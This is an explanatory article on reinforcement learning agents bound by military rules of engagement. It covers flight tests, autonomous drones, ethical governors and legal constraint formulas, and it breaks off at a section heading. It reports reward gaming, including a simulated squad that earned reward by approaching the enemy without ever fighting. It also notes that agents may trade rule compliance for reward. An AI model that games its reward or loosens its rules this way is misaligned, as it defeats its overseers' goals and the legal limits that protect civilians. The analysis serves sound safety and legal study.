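# Reinforcement learning under rules of engagement: adapting military agents in operation and keeping them within the rules

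## What does it mean for a learning agent to act under rules of engagement?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to raise later scores. Rules of engagement (ROE) are orders that specify when, where, against whom and with whose permission the military may use force. A learning agent acts under rules of engagement when it helps to choose military actions and those orders limit its choice.

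Reinforcement learning is hard to reconcile with rules of engagement because an agent learns by making mistakes and measuring them, while the rules forbid some mistakes outright, including some that would teach it a good deal. An agent trained in simulation will still meet waters, vessels and behaviour that the simulation left out, so its owners have a reason to let it keep learning during operations. It is an open question whether an agent can reduce its errors this way without ever breaking a legal or procedural limit.

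### The patrol vessel and its agent

A learning agent might serve on a patrol vessel that escorts merchant ships through a busy strait. Whenever another craft comes close, the agent can hold, warn the craft, ask a human commander for permission to use force, or use force. The state is the situation at a given moment, including the positions and speeds of everything nearby and the answer to any request for permission. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number its designers chose to represent success. Here the reward might be one point for every merchant ship that reaches port, minus a small amount for every hour of delay. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward.

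The usual mathematical model for such problems is the Markov decision process, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out at length. Condensed to one line, the agent looks for the policy

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t),\quad s_{t+1}\sim P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t).$$

At step *t* the policy π picks an action *a* in state *s*, the environment moves to a new state with probability given by *P*, and the reward function *R* gives the step a reward. The best policy, π*, has the highest expected total reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, Murphy calculates, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, which gives the agent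 a mild incentive to hurry. With γ at 0, only the next reward counts, so the agent would get no credit for a warning that prevents a collision ten minutes later.

The formula does not include any rules. If the designers reward only prompt arrivals, the best-scoring policy might well use force against any craft that threatens a delay. They could deduct points for a breach, but a large enough reward can outweigh the deduction, so researchers often record broken constraints in a separate number, called the cost, and limit it.

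The formula also assumes that the agent observes the true state, which it does not do at sea. A radar blip or a blurred shape on camera may be a fishing boat or an attacker. For such cases Murphy describes a harder model, the partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent assigns a probability to each thing the craft might be and updates these probabilities, called its belief state, with every new observation. The best policy follows in principle from the belief state, but computing it is "wildly intractable", as Murphy puts it, so engineers approximate it. Even if the learning goes well, some of the vessel's errors will therefore come from its sensors and some from the approximation.

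Finally, the agent must explore by sometimes trying actions with uncertain results to find out which ones work. Exploring means passing up actions that have scored well so far, but an agent that never explores can settle on a mediocre habit. For example, an agent that has only ever held has no data on what warnings achieve.

### Rules of engagement and the law above them

States classify most of their real rules of engagement, so outsiders rely on published model rules. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) contains a menu of rules that any country can adapt for training or operations. Its four drafters were serving or retired officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States. National authorities issue the rules for a given operation, or the governing body of an international organisation such as the United Nations issues them with national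 agreement. The rules are lawful commands in some countries and guidance in others.

Each rule in the handbook permits, restricts or prohibits something, often with a blank for a mission's drafters to fill in with a place, a group or a level of authority. If the rules do not address a measure, commanders must assume that they have no authority for it beyond self-defence. An agent that learns by trial and error starts from the opposite default, because it can try anything its designers have not blocked.

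International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, ranks above the rules of engagement and binds a force whatever its orders. Three of its principles recur in the debate on military AI. Distinction requires a force to tell civilians and civilian objects from combatants and military objectives, and to direct operations only against combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack that may be expected to cause incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precaution requires a force to take constant care during an operation to spare civilians and civilian objects.

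Rules of engagement may be stricter than this law but never looser. Cole and colleagues note that some governments accept less incidental harm than the law allows, and a commander may go further and prohibit any attack in which collateral damage is foreseeable. Likewise, commanders may restrict the use of the rules they receive but cannot authorise their forces to exceed them. *Basics of Law of Armed Conflict*, an American military text, requires soldiers and Marines to comply with the law in all operations and with any further restrictions in the rules. An agent can therefore break its rules of engagement without breaking the law, for instance by using force in an area that a government has closed for diplomatic reasons. But an unlawful attack remains unlawful even if the rules permit it.

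Cole and colleagues state that missions and tasks come through operations orders, while rules of engagement supply authorisations and limits. This division fits a learning agent fairly well, with the mission supplying the reward and the rules supplying the constraints. The agent needs both. Compliance alone is a poor measure of its performance, because a patrol vessel could comply perfectly by staying in harbour, where it would protect no merchant ships.

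The limits can also change. In *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (Lieber Institute, 2024), Tobias Vestner proposed using rules of engagement to govern military AI, partly because named authorities can change them as events develop. He thought this useful for systems that learn from new inputs. An agent at sea may therefore face a new limit that played no part in its training. Only people in the chain of command can change a limit, however much experience the agent gains.

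### The three rules of the example

The patrol vessel's agent works under three rules, simplified from kinds that appear in the Sanremo handbook:

- The zone rule: no force inside a protected zone.
- The permission rule: no force without a commander's permission.
- The identification rule: no force against a vessel that has not been positively identified.

The zone is a marked area of sea with known coordinates, so compliance depends almost entirely on accurate positions. The permission rule corresponds to what Cole and colleagues call a retained rule, which nobody may use until a specified commander gives positive approval. Such approval can cover a period, an area, a whole mission or, as on the patrol vessel, a single case.

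That choice determines whether the agent counts as an autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) offers a base definition under which an autonomous weapon can identify, select and engage targets "without contemporaneous human input". On a plain reading, the patrol agent doesn't meet this definition, because a human approves each use of force. The same agent, with the same policy, would meet it if given standing permission for the whole strait.

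Positive identification is a difficult case because an agent can follow the required procedure and still misidentify a vessel, possibly killing civilians. The handbook lets the authorities specify the means of identification, from sight alone to a stated number or combination of sensors and signals. The law also has its own requirements. The Department of Defense's *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual* announced the third update to the American Law of War Manual since 2015, which expanded the discussion of how a force determines whether a person or object is a lawful target.

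According to Cole and colleagues, the rules for a mission generally do not limit the right of individuals and units to defend themselves, though national laws differ. In the example, that right belongs to the vessel's human crew. The agent has no self-defence exception, so the three rules bind it in every situation.

### Learning at sea, updating in port and replanning

People use "online adaptation" for at least three different things, with very different risks. The mildest is replanning with a fixed policy. If a craft turns towards the convoy, the agent uses the new position to choose again, but the parameters it learned in training stay the same. AlphaGo, the Go program that defeated the champion Lee Sedol, worked like this, searching ahead through possible moves at every turn with a policy that was already fixed.

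Between-mission updating changes the policy itself, but only in port. Engineers collect the records of a voyage, retrain the agent, test the new version and install it before the next departure. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), which argues that deployed agents should keep learning, depicts such a system's performance as a sawtooth. Performance falls as conditions diverge from the training data, until it reaches a minimum that human experts have set, and retraining raises it again.

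With in-mission learning, the policy changes at sea between encounters. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (2026) describes the conditions for such learning. The machine learns from whatever data the mission supplies, with nobody selecting the examples, and has only the computing power it carries. There is a body of theory for such agents. Abel and Precup (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, define continual reinforcement learning as the setting in which the best agents never stop learning.

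Behdin and colleagues think most real deployments belong to that setting, provided that a trustworthy reward keeps arriving. Their evidence comes from commercial systems. The ride-hailing company Lyft lets its matching system learn from each outcome as it comes in, which earned it over $30 million a year in additional revenue. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, repeats its cycle of deployment and data collection every one and a half to two hours. Its users accepted suggestions at a 28% higher rate while seeing 21% fewer of them. Unlike the use of force, both applications provide plentiful feedback, and a mistake only delays a passenger by some minutes or makes a programmer press an extra key.

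The same paper considers the objection that engineers can test a frozen policy exhaustively and catalogue its failures before anyone relies on it. It replies that a frozen policy becomes outdated, which is also dangerous. This is a fair argument for updating the patrol vessel's agent, but it does not show that the agent has to be updated at sea. Lundgren and Wood are much more critical of weapons that learn in use, which they think almost certainly could not undergo the testing that armed forces must carry out before fielding them. They also point out that autonomy does not imply learning. A landmine, for example, does not learn but is an autonomous weapon under the most widely used definition.

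Some designs fall between replanning and learning. An agent may keep its trained parameters frozen and still write lessons into a memory during the mission, as the field-adaptive design does, or carry them in the text or data it processes. Behdin and colleagues accept that the second kind of adaptation can in principle count as continual learning. For the patrol vessel, it is enough to ask whether a stored lesson from Monday's encounter changes what the agent does in an identical situation on Tuesday. If it does, the agent's policy has changed for the purposes of the people who tested it in port. Revising the probability that the craft it is facing is a fishing boat is ordinary replanning.

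### What a smaller error margin would mean

"Reducing error margins" is similarly vague, because an agent has several margins and they can change independently. The most familiar is the misidentification rate, which is 2% if the agent labels 1,000 craft and gets 20 wrong. That figure includes both attackers mistaken for fishing boats and fishing boats mistaken for attackers, and only the second kind of error can lead to unlawful force. When the agent predicts harm, the margin is the difference between the predicted harm and the actual harm. For example, the agent might predict that a use of force will damage only the target vessel, when it also damages a nearby ferry.

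The standard measure for the choice of action is regret, which Murphy describes as the difference between the expected reward of the agent's policy and that of a reference policy. Suppose the agent holds the convoy for two hours when a warning would have cleared the way in ten minutes. It identified the other craft correctly and harmed nobody, but it lost time that a better policy would have saved. Regret can fall over a season while the agent misidentifies craft as often as before. Regret measures only reward, so it can even fall because the agent has begun to follow a rule less strictly.

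### Where learning and the rules collide

A small calculation shows how trial and error narrows a margin. Suppose the agent doesn't know how often a warning turns a craft away, so it starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It then applies the textbook update that Murphy gives for such problems. After 10 warnings, 8 of them successful, it estimates the rate at 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.12. After 100 warnings, 80 of them successful, the estimate is 0.79 and the standard deviation 0.04. Narrowing the margin to a third of what it was after 10 warnings involved 20 failures in all, which are acceptable because a failed warning breaks no rule.

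The agent is never allowed to use force inside the protected zone, so without some other source of information, its estimate of how well force would work there stays at 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.29, after any number of missions. This ignorance is harmless for the zone rule, because the designers can give the agent the zone's coordinates and it will never need the estimate.

That solution does not work for the identification rule, because the designers can state the rule but cannot tell the agent in advance what each blurred shape will turn out to be. The cases that would teach it most are the doubtful ones, in which the craft could be either a fishing boat or an attacker. If the agent used force in those cases to see what happened, it would learn quickly but kill some fishermen. It can therefore learn only from recorded encounters in which it held fire, warned or asked, and in which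 somebody later established what the craft was.

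## Does any military system learn while it operates?

In the best-documented cases, military systems learn only before or between missions, and people decide when to install a new version. Learned policies have flown real fighter aircraft since December 2022, and engineers have changed some of them overnight between flights.

News reports tend to call all of these systems "AI", which hides the important difference between a model that labels a shape as a truck and a policy that decides what to do about the truck.

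### An agent trained for a single mission

The US Army Cyber Institute is developing a prototype planning tool that trains a new agent for each mission. According to *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026), a junior leader enters the objective and the enemy's expected position in a planning app that the Army already uses. The tool recreates the situation in a simulator, where an agent practises by trial and error and is meant to recommend a course of action. The agent chooses actions, but it learns only in simulation before the mission starts, and a human decides whether to take its advice.

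Small units often have only a few hours to plan, so Corbett set a six-hour limit for returning a result. Training ran on one consumer graphics card, in a computer costing $4,000 to $5,000, to approximate what a unit could have on site. In the test, a squad of about ten simulated soldiers faced an enemy squad in a replica of a training village in California. Early attempts took more than eight hours, but a full run took 3.8 hours with the simulator running at 50 times normal speed.

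Corbett published the reward table. The agent gains 5 points for eliminating the enemy squad and loses 5 for losing its own. Each individual casualty on either side counts for about half a point. The agent also gains 0.002 points for each decision that brings it closer to the enemy, and loses the same amount or less for moving away or hitting an obstacle. The table has no entry for civilians or for rules of engagement. Adding one would not have been enough, because the agent observes only its own coordinates and those of its objective, so it could not detect a civilian.

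Corbett ran the training five times with different settings:

| Training run | Enemy losses per simulated mission | Own losses per simulated mission | Average reward | Minutes (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 7.75 | 229 |
| No bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations | 0 | 0 | 8.20 | 155 |
| Slower learning rate | 0 | 1 | 1.77 | 209 |
| Shorter horizon | 0 | 0 | 8.66 | 212 |
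| Fewer rewards for kills and losses | 1 | 0.5 | 2.04 | 211 |

Every run finished within six hours, but none produced an agent that could destroy the enemy squad, which was its task. The three runs with the highest rewards inflicted no losses. In the run without the exploration bonus, the 8.20 points can only have come from moving closer, the only positive entry in the table besides inflicting losses. Earning that many points takes at least 4,100 decisions to approach, and the simulated mission was capped at 5,000 steps, so the squad apparently spent most of its time walking towards the enemy without ever fighting it. Anyone who looked only at the reward would have thought the training had worked.

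Corbett attributes the failure to the agent settling too early on a mediocre solution, and concludes that pure reinforcement learning is probably not enough for this job. The proposed remedy, still untested, is to start the agent from the leader's own plan. The result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because it was published in 2018 and comes from one method on one small computer. The simulator was also crude, with soldiers unable to enter buildings or take cover in them.

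Other military simulations have left out the rules too. *Reinforcement learning for autonomous and novel behavior in OneSAF* (Kelly, Pevey and Roach), a presentation on agents in an Army combat simulator, bases the reward on speed, distance to the destination, the health of both sides and a penalty for going out of bounds. Only the penalty resembles a rule of engagement. The presentation attributes the agent's inventive solutions partly to having "essentially no rules (find a way to win)". That is reasonable for exploring ideas in a simulator, but such an agent has never practised winning within limits. Larger simulated battles are difficult even without such rules. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (Black, 2024) split the decisions in a wargame among a hierarchy of learned agents, modelled on a military chain of command, but initial tests showed no improvement in performance.

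### Fighter aircraft with new software every morning

The best public evidence about learned policies in real machines comes from the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that experimental software can fly it. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used the aircraft to test agents in mock dogfights for its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. ACE grew out of a contest held entirely in simulation. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) describes one entrant, which learned several specialised policies and switched between them during a fight.

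The ACE agents learned in "billions" of simulations with varying conditions and mission rules of engagement, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. They consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but the simulator had no rule against overloading the airframe. Engineers added that limit before the live flights. The simulated wins are therefore a poor guide to how the agents would have done within a real aircraft's limits.

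In December 2022 the X-62A made 12 flights with agents from ACE and a sister programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). AFRL quotes an official from the sister programme as saying that the team could fly an agent, update it with the flight data and fly the new version within hours. FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that ACE engineers made changes overnight and reprogrammed the aircraft for the next morning. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports changes to over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights. That figure does not measure how much the agents learned, because engineers also edit software by hand.

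All of this is between-mission updating, with test flights in place of missions. The team came closest to changing a policy mid-mission when it switched agents in the air. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that, according to James Valpiani, then commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, the crew could switch among several versions of the same agent between rounds of combat. The patrol vessel's crew could do the same with two policies that engineers had tested in port. The vessel would behave differently after the switch, but neither policy would have learned anything at sea.

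In the dogfights against a human-flown F-16 in September 2023, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) lists safety requirements that the agents had to meet, such as avoiding collisions, and "ethical requirements", which included combat training rules, weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire. The aircraft also had "safety trips", software designed to prevent dangerous or unethical actions, and two pilots on board who could switch the agent off but never had to during the dogfights. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* quotes a member of the programme as saying that there were no violations of the training rules during the test campaign.

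This clean record is encouraging because weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire resemble real rules of engagement. But it covers a series of changing agents, backed by safety software and human pilots, and neither Kohler nor The War Zone reports how often the safety trips activated. The opponent was a known F-16, so the flights did not test anything like the patrol vessel's identification rule. Officials also withheld the win rates and acknowledged gaps between simulation and flight.

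*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested an action filter in a separate experiment on the same aircraft. The filter blends the pilot's commands with a safe manoeuvre as the aircraft approaches a limit. It enforced limits on acceleration, altitude and location in all 14 test scenarios, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. The location limit works much like the patrol vessel's zone rule. However, the commands came from a human pilot, so the flights do not show how well the filter would work with a learned policy.

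The tests have since become more realistic. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) listed the lack of real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative opponents among the X-62A's limitations. AI agents overcame the first limitation in April 2026, when they used live data from an infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts in eight flights, as D'Urso (2026) reports in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*. That month the Air Force also tested software rules that stop autonomous vehicles from exceeding limits set by their users, according to its *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

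By July 2026 an AI agent was also flying a modified F-16 from the ordinary fleet, with a pilot able to take control by flipping a switch. In the announcement of those flights (DARPA, 2026), Valpiani cautioned that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI will perform and whether people can trust it in real war.

Sweden has also tested a learned agent. In May and June 2025 the manufacturer Saab and the defence company Helsing flew Helsing's agent, Centaur, three times on a Gripen E fighter. Saab (2025) says that Centaur flew manoeuvres for combat beyond visual range and cued the pilot to fire. So a human still decided whether to fire, as under the patrol vessel's permission rule. In the third flight the opponent was a real Gripen D, Breaking Defense reports, and a safety pilot was on board throughout.

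Helsing trained Centaur by reinforcement learning in simulation. According to Army Recognition, Helsing's vice president for AI said that the version flown on 3 June had gained the equivalent of 50 years of pilot experience in a few hours. This does not establish whether the same version had flown on 28 May. Airframer reports that the third flight tested Centaur's adaptability by varying speeds, angles and starting positions. A fixed policy can pass such a test because good training prepares it for many starting positions, so this kind of adaptability is not evidence that Centaur learned in the air.

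Developers rely on simulation because an agent needs a great deal of experience, and data from real aircraft are scarce, expensive and often classified, as *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) points out. An agent that learned only from its own flights would have very little data.

### Recognition models and footage from the war

Recognition models have a much larger supply of real data. Сизов (2026) reports in *Вперше росіян на полі бою знищив український ШІ безпілотник* that Enabled Intelligence, an American company, has added more than 500,000 hours of combat drone footage from Ukraine to a library for training military models. The footage is meant to help developers build automatic target recognition. This example shows that data from a war can be used to train models, but not whether or how quickly the retrained models reach drones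 at the front.

Retraining a recognition model is also easier than retraining a policy. A person can label the footage afterwards, and the correct label does not depend on anything the model did. The model can therefore learn from its mistakes on recordings made by human-piloted drones, without using force or taking any other action. But a recording of a policy in operation shows only what happened after the action it took. If the patrol vessel held when a boat came close, the recording will not show whether a warning would have worked better.

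Retraining can still change what a system does. If engineers give the patrol vessel a new recognition model that misclassifies more fishing boats as attackers, the agent will ask more often for permission to use force, even though its policy has not changed.

### The autonomous drones in Ukraine

In two incidents reported in 2026, drones killed people, apparently without a human choosing the final target. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, the head of a Ukrainian drone manufacturer, described the first to journalists as a one-time test near Bakhmut about two years earlier. According to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026), the drones flew to the front line and then switched to a mode in which they were to find and attack any target in a given area. Human-piloted drones later found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers.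 The account relies on the manufacturer's word, and ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) presents it as a claim.

The second incident took place on 6 July 2026, when a small Russian drone hit a wall on its way to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage of this and other drones and believe that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (Tu.no, 2026), which relays a New York Times report. *AI Is Killing Autonomously* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) adds that operators had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks and that it flew without a link to any human.

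Neither case offers evidence of learning in use. Castellanos-Jankiewicz explains that developers train such models in advance to recognise a category of target, which is consistent with a fixed model. The same article says machine learning systems can "adapt in real time", but this is a general statement about the technology, not a finding about these drones. A drone that destroys itself on impact and has no radio link also cannot learn from the result of its attack or pass the lesson on to another drone. At Bakhmut, people learned the result afterwards from other drones. If the reports are right, both weapons were still autonomous under Lundgren and Wood's definition.

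### The Army researchers' verdict of 2022

Asher, Basak and colleagues (2022), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, reviewed 14 reinforcement learning methods that might coordinate teams of military robots. They found that every method failed to meet at least one demand of a military engagement, and judged the methods "not mature enough to be deployed off the shelf". None had guaranteed performance in conditions that differed in any way from those in training. An agent would typically need retraining whenever the opponent's behaviour, its own equipment, its team or its objectives changed. Nor had anyone verified that an agent could operate for much longer than the engagements it had trained on, for example for days or weeks when those engagements lasted ten hours.

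The survey does not prove that learned policies cannot leave the simulator, since agents began to fly the X-62A in December of the same year. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reports that AI systems now routinely fly mock dogfights. But Asher and colleagues were considering a harder problem, in which dozens of machines cooperate in a battle where almost anything could change. The X-62A dogfights and the Gripen flights involved one agent in one aircraft, with a pilot ready to take over. In DARPA's video about the 2023 flights, Valpiani said that no civil or military pathway existed to certify machine learning agents for flight-critical systems.

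The survey's point about retraining has held up better. The X-62A's engineers revised their software almost every day, and AGAMOTTO trains a new agent for every mission. A change in the rules of engagement could require retraining too. If a commander closes a new area of sea while the patrol vessel is under way, an agent that must be retrained to follow the change will be out of date until it returns to port. The crew would need some way to impose the new limit from outside the policy.

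The public record of these cases indicates that policies that choose actions have been updated between missions, in as little as a few hours. It does not document a military agent that changes its own policy during a mission. This is only weak evidence that no such agent exists, because the Pentagon classified even the dogfight results, and a force with such an agent would have good reason to hide it, since an opponent who knew could stage encounters to mislead the agent. But people outside a programme cannot use its secret successes to judge the risk. None of these programmes has published a violation rate for an agent that learns during a mission, so the case for allowing such learning has to rest on theory and on experiments with other machines.

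## Can rules of engagement be written as constraints?

To prove that a learning agent stays within its rules, the rules must first be written in a form that a computer can check. This is easy for some rules of engagement, but nobody has shown how to do it for others. Most of the difficulty comes from checking the facts that a rule refers to, and rarely from the rule's logic. For example, a computer can check a stored coordinate much more easily than the intentions of a stranger in a boat.

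### What the computer would have to know

The first three rows below are the patrol vessel's own rules. The last two are typical of what a real mission would add.

| Rule | What the check needs | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| No force inside the protected zone | Positions and the zone's coordinates | Computable in advance |
| No force without a commander's permission | A record of current permissions | Computable in advance |
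| No force against an unidentified vessel | What the vessel is | Depends on an uncertain fact |
| Force only in response to hostile intent | What the other crew means to do | Calls for judgement |
| No excessive harm to civilians | Expected harm, expected advantage and a standard of excess | Calls for judgement |

Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2017), in *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*, name no-fly zones, time limits and permission prerequisites as constraints that operators can add to a robot's orders. The zone rule is the simplest to write:

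$$\forall t:\quad a_t=\text{force}\ \Rightarrow\ x_t\notin Z$$

At every step *t*, if the agent's action *a* is to use force, the position *x* of the other craft must lie outside *Z*, the set of all points in the protected zone. In English, "No force inside a protected zone" could refer to the position of the patrol vessel, the other craft or the damage. The formula restricts only the position of the other craft, so it would allow force against a craft just outside the zone even if that force damaged something inside. The officers and lawyers who draft the rule should choose which meaning applies, but in practice a programmer could easily make that choice without noticing.

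The permission rule also needs care because each approval covers a single case. The record of an approval has to name a commander, a craft and an expiry time, which makes the rule trivial to check.

Drafters could write the identification rule in two obvious ways, and both change its meaning. They could require a procedure, such as agreement between two sensors, but compliance then means only that the sensors agreed. Or they could set a threshold, so that the agent may use force only if it is at least 99% certain that the craft is an attacker. If its probabilities are accurate and it uses force in 1,000 cases that just meet the threshold, it will attack the wrong vessel about ten times without violating the rule as written. A higher threshold would reduce these errors but make the agent hold fire more often against real attackers, and no threshold helps much if the probabilities are wrong.

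Hostile intent is even harder to write as a constraint. A craft speeding towards the convoy may be attacking or may be hurrying for a harmless reason, and its radar track could be the same in both cases. Programmers could substitute a rule about speed and distance, but that rule couldn't distinguish an attack from a harmless approach when the tracks are the same. Proportionality is also difficult, because even perfect predictions of the harm and the military advantage wouldn't settle how much harm is excessive.

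### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech built an early system for checking actions against such rules, funded by the US Army Research Office. Their "ethical governor" is a filter between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner explain that they named it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits.

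The governor stores each rule as a record with seven fields: its type (prohibition or obligation), its origin in the law or the rules of engagement, whether it is active, a short description, a full description, a classification and a logical form. One rule prohibits attacks near cultural landmarks. Its logical form is true when the system has identified a target and the target is close to such a landmark.

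When the control software proposes force, the governor works through a fixed sequence:

1. It proceeds only if someone has authorised force and assumed responsibility, and if military necessity exists.
2. It checks that the system has identified the target with sufficient certainty.
3. It evaluates every active prohibition. If even one applies, it suppresses the force and reports which one to the planning software and the operator.
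4. It evaluates the obligations. At least one must require force, or the governor suppresses it.
5. It looks for a way of acting that keeps expected civilian harm as low as possible and within the limit for a target of that importance. If it finds none, it suppresses the force.

When the constraints block a use of force, the machine normally continues its mission without force. It also refrains from force when the rules don't cover a situation, as under the Sanremo handbook, and when the target is uncertain.

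The fourth step fits real rules of engagement less well. Many of them permit force without requiring it, which leaves a commander free to hold fire. The governor has only prohibitions and obligations, so somebody would have to rewrite each permission as an obligation before the machine could act on it. Once an obligation applies and the other checks succeed, the algorithm has no further step that could withhold force. Any decision to hold fire for other reasons would have to come from the software that proposes the action.

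Arkin and colleagues tested a prototype governor in a simulator, on an uncrewed aircraft whose control software was set to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, loosely modelled on a real event, enemy soldiers were attending a funeral inside an area where the mission allowed attacks. The governor classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocked the attack. In another scenario, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a stationary taxi. The governor allowed an attack that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi.

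The second result depended on a small table in which the designers had entered hypothetical values, for illustration, for how much civilian harm each level of military importance could justify. In the taxi case, the governor therefore looked up its designers' judgement of proportionality rather than making its own.

These demonstrations show that the logic works when it receives correct facts, but they don't measure how often a real system would receive them. Arkin and colleagues assume that a machine can reliably distinguish targets and measure its own uncertainty, and they concede that this was "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They expected machines to surpass humans eventually, thanks to more sensors and faster processing. Until a system does so in its actual surroundings, every mistake its recognition software makes will carry over into the governor's decisions.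 If the patrol vessel's software labels a fishing boat an attacker with high certainty, the second step will let the error through, and no later step re-examines the boat.

The same paper adds an "ethical adaptor" that tightens the machine's limits after unexpected harm. More recently, *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, describes a scheme for scoring whole systems before deployment. The scheme, funded by DARPA and still under development, simulates many variants of a mission. A military lawyer defines the minimum standard, and the software scores a system 0 if its proposed use is illegal, 1 if it meets the minimum, and higher if it improves on the minimum.

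### Checking the orders before departure

The governor checks one proposed action at a time. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022), at the US Naval Postgraduate School and the defence company Raytheon, instead check the whole mission order before the vehicle leaves. Their paper, *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, represents a mission as a flow chart of goals that both officers and machines can read. Each goal can have three exits: success, failure and constraint. The vehicle takes the constraint exit when it detects that continuing would break a limit.

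A separate exit is useful because a constraint often calls for a different response than a failure. An engine breakdown may end the patrol vessel's mission, but if the vessel cannot get permission to use force, it should hold and perhaps ask again. The 2017 version of the design also used this exit when time ran out or when the vehicle could not tell whether it had succeeded.

The researchers then translate the flow chart into an ontology, a formal description of the mission's goals, vehicles and constraints and the relations between them. The ontology records which goals each vehicle can carry out and which imminent breaches it can detect. Software can therefore reject an order that applies the identification rule to a vessel that cannot identify anything. It can also check that at least one route through the chart achieves the mission and that no route breaks a constraint.

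This is a stronger result than a few successful simulations, but it holds only for the mission as the ontology describes it. Brutzman and colleagues assume that the vehicle can recognise an imminent breach and that the mission plan has already resolved any competing priorities. Whoever fills in the file states whether a vessel can identify attackers, and the check does not measure how often the vessel identifies them correctly.

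A more technical problem is that the ontology language treats missing information as unknown, not as false. A restriction can therefore lead the software to infer things that nobody listed. For example, if an order requires identification by two sensors and the file lists only one, the software may conclude that a second sensor exists instead of reporting an error. Brutzman and colleagues were exploring another language to avoid such inferences.

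They are also sceptical of reinforcement learning, because an agent that maximises rewards may put a mission goal above a rule. They propose instead that one legally accountable person understand and approve the order. That works well for zones and permissions, which the person can read on a chart, but it would be much harder for them to vouch for an estimate of civilian harm.

### Learned estimates and explicit legal tests

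A third design accepts that some of the facts must come from machine learning. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, divide a hypothetical system into two parts. In the first, learned models predict what each possible decision would cause and convert the predictions into numbers. In the second, explicit rules test those numbers against the law, so that an investigator can see which test a decision passed or failed. The proportionality test is

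$$\frac{IH}{MA}\leq p,$$

where *IH* is the expected incidental harm to civilians, *MA* is the expected military advantage and *p* is the highest acceptable ratio. The proposal gives no value for *p*, and international humanitarian law does not supply one.

Holding fire causes no incidental harm and may bring no military advantage, in which case the ratio of harm to advantage is zero divided by zero, which is undefined, even though holding fire is the one action that cannot violate the test's purpose. A second formula, for the duty to minimise harm, selects the decision with the lowest ratio. If one decision has a harm of 1 and an advantage of 2 (a ratio of 0.5), and another has a harm of 4 and an advantage of 10 (a ratio of 0.4), the formula selects the second, which causes four times the harm. The law lets commanders consider military success when they choose precautions, so this choice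 may sometimes be defensible, but a formula that always selects the lowest ratio is hard to describe as minimising harm.

The numbers would come from human annotators, who would rate possible outcomes by how much each serves or harms values such as civilian life. A model would then learn to predict their ratings. Kwik and colleagues acknowledge that commanders don't put numbers on harm or advantage and that assessments of both are largely qualitative and subjective. They conclude that the law allows opaque neural networks in this part of the system, as long as the legal tests remain transparent.

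This is the weakest step in the proposal, because disputes over proportionality are usually about the estimates. An investigator could confirm that 3 divided by 10 was below the threshold and still not know why the system rated the harm at 3. The design is more convincing for facts that are easier to establish. The paper predicts that software will soon be able to tell military from civilian aircraft, for instance, but it treats separating combatants from civilians as much harder. It is a position paper, and its authors have not built the system.

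### A proportionality model with 54 cases

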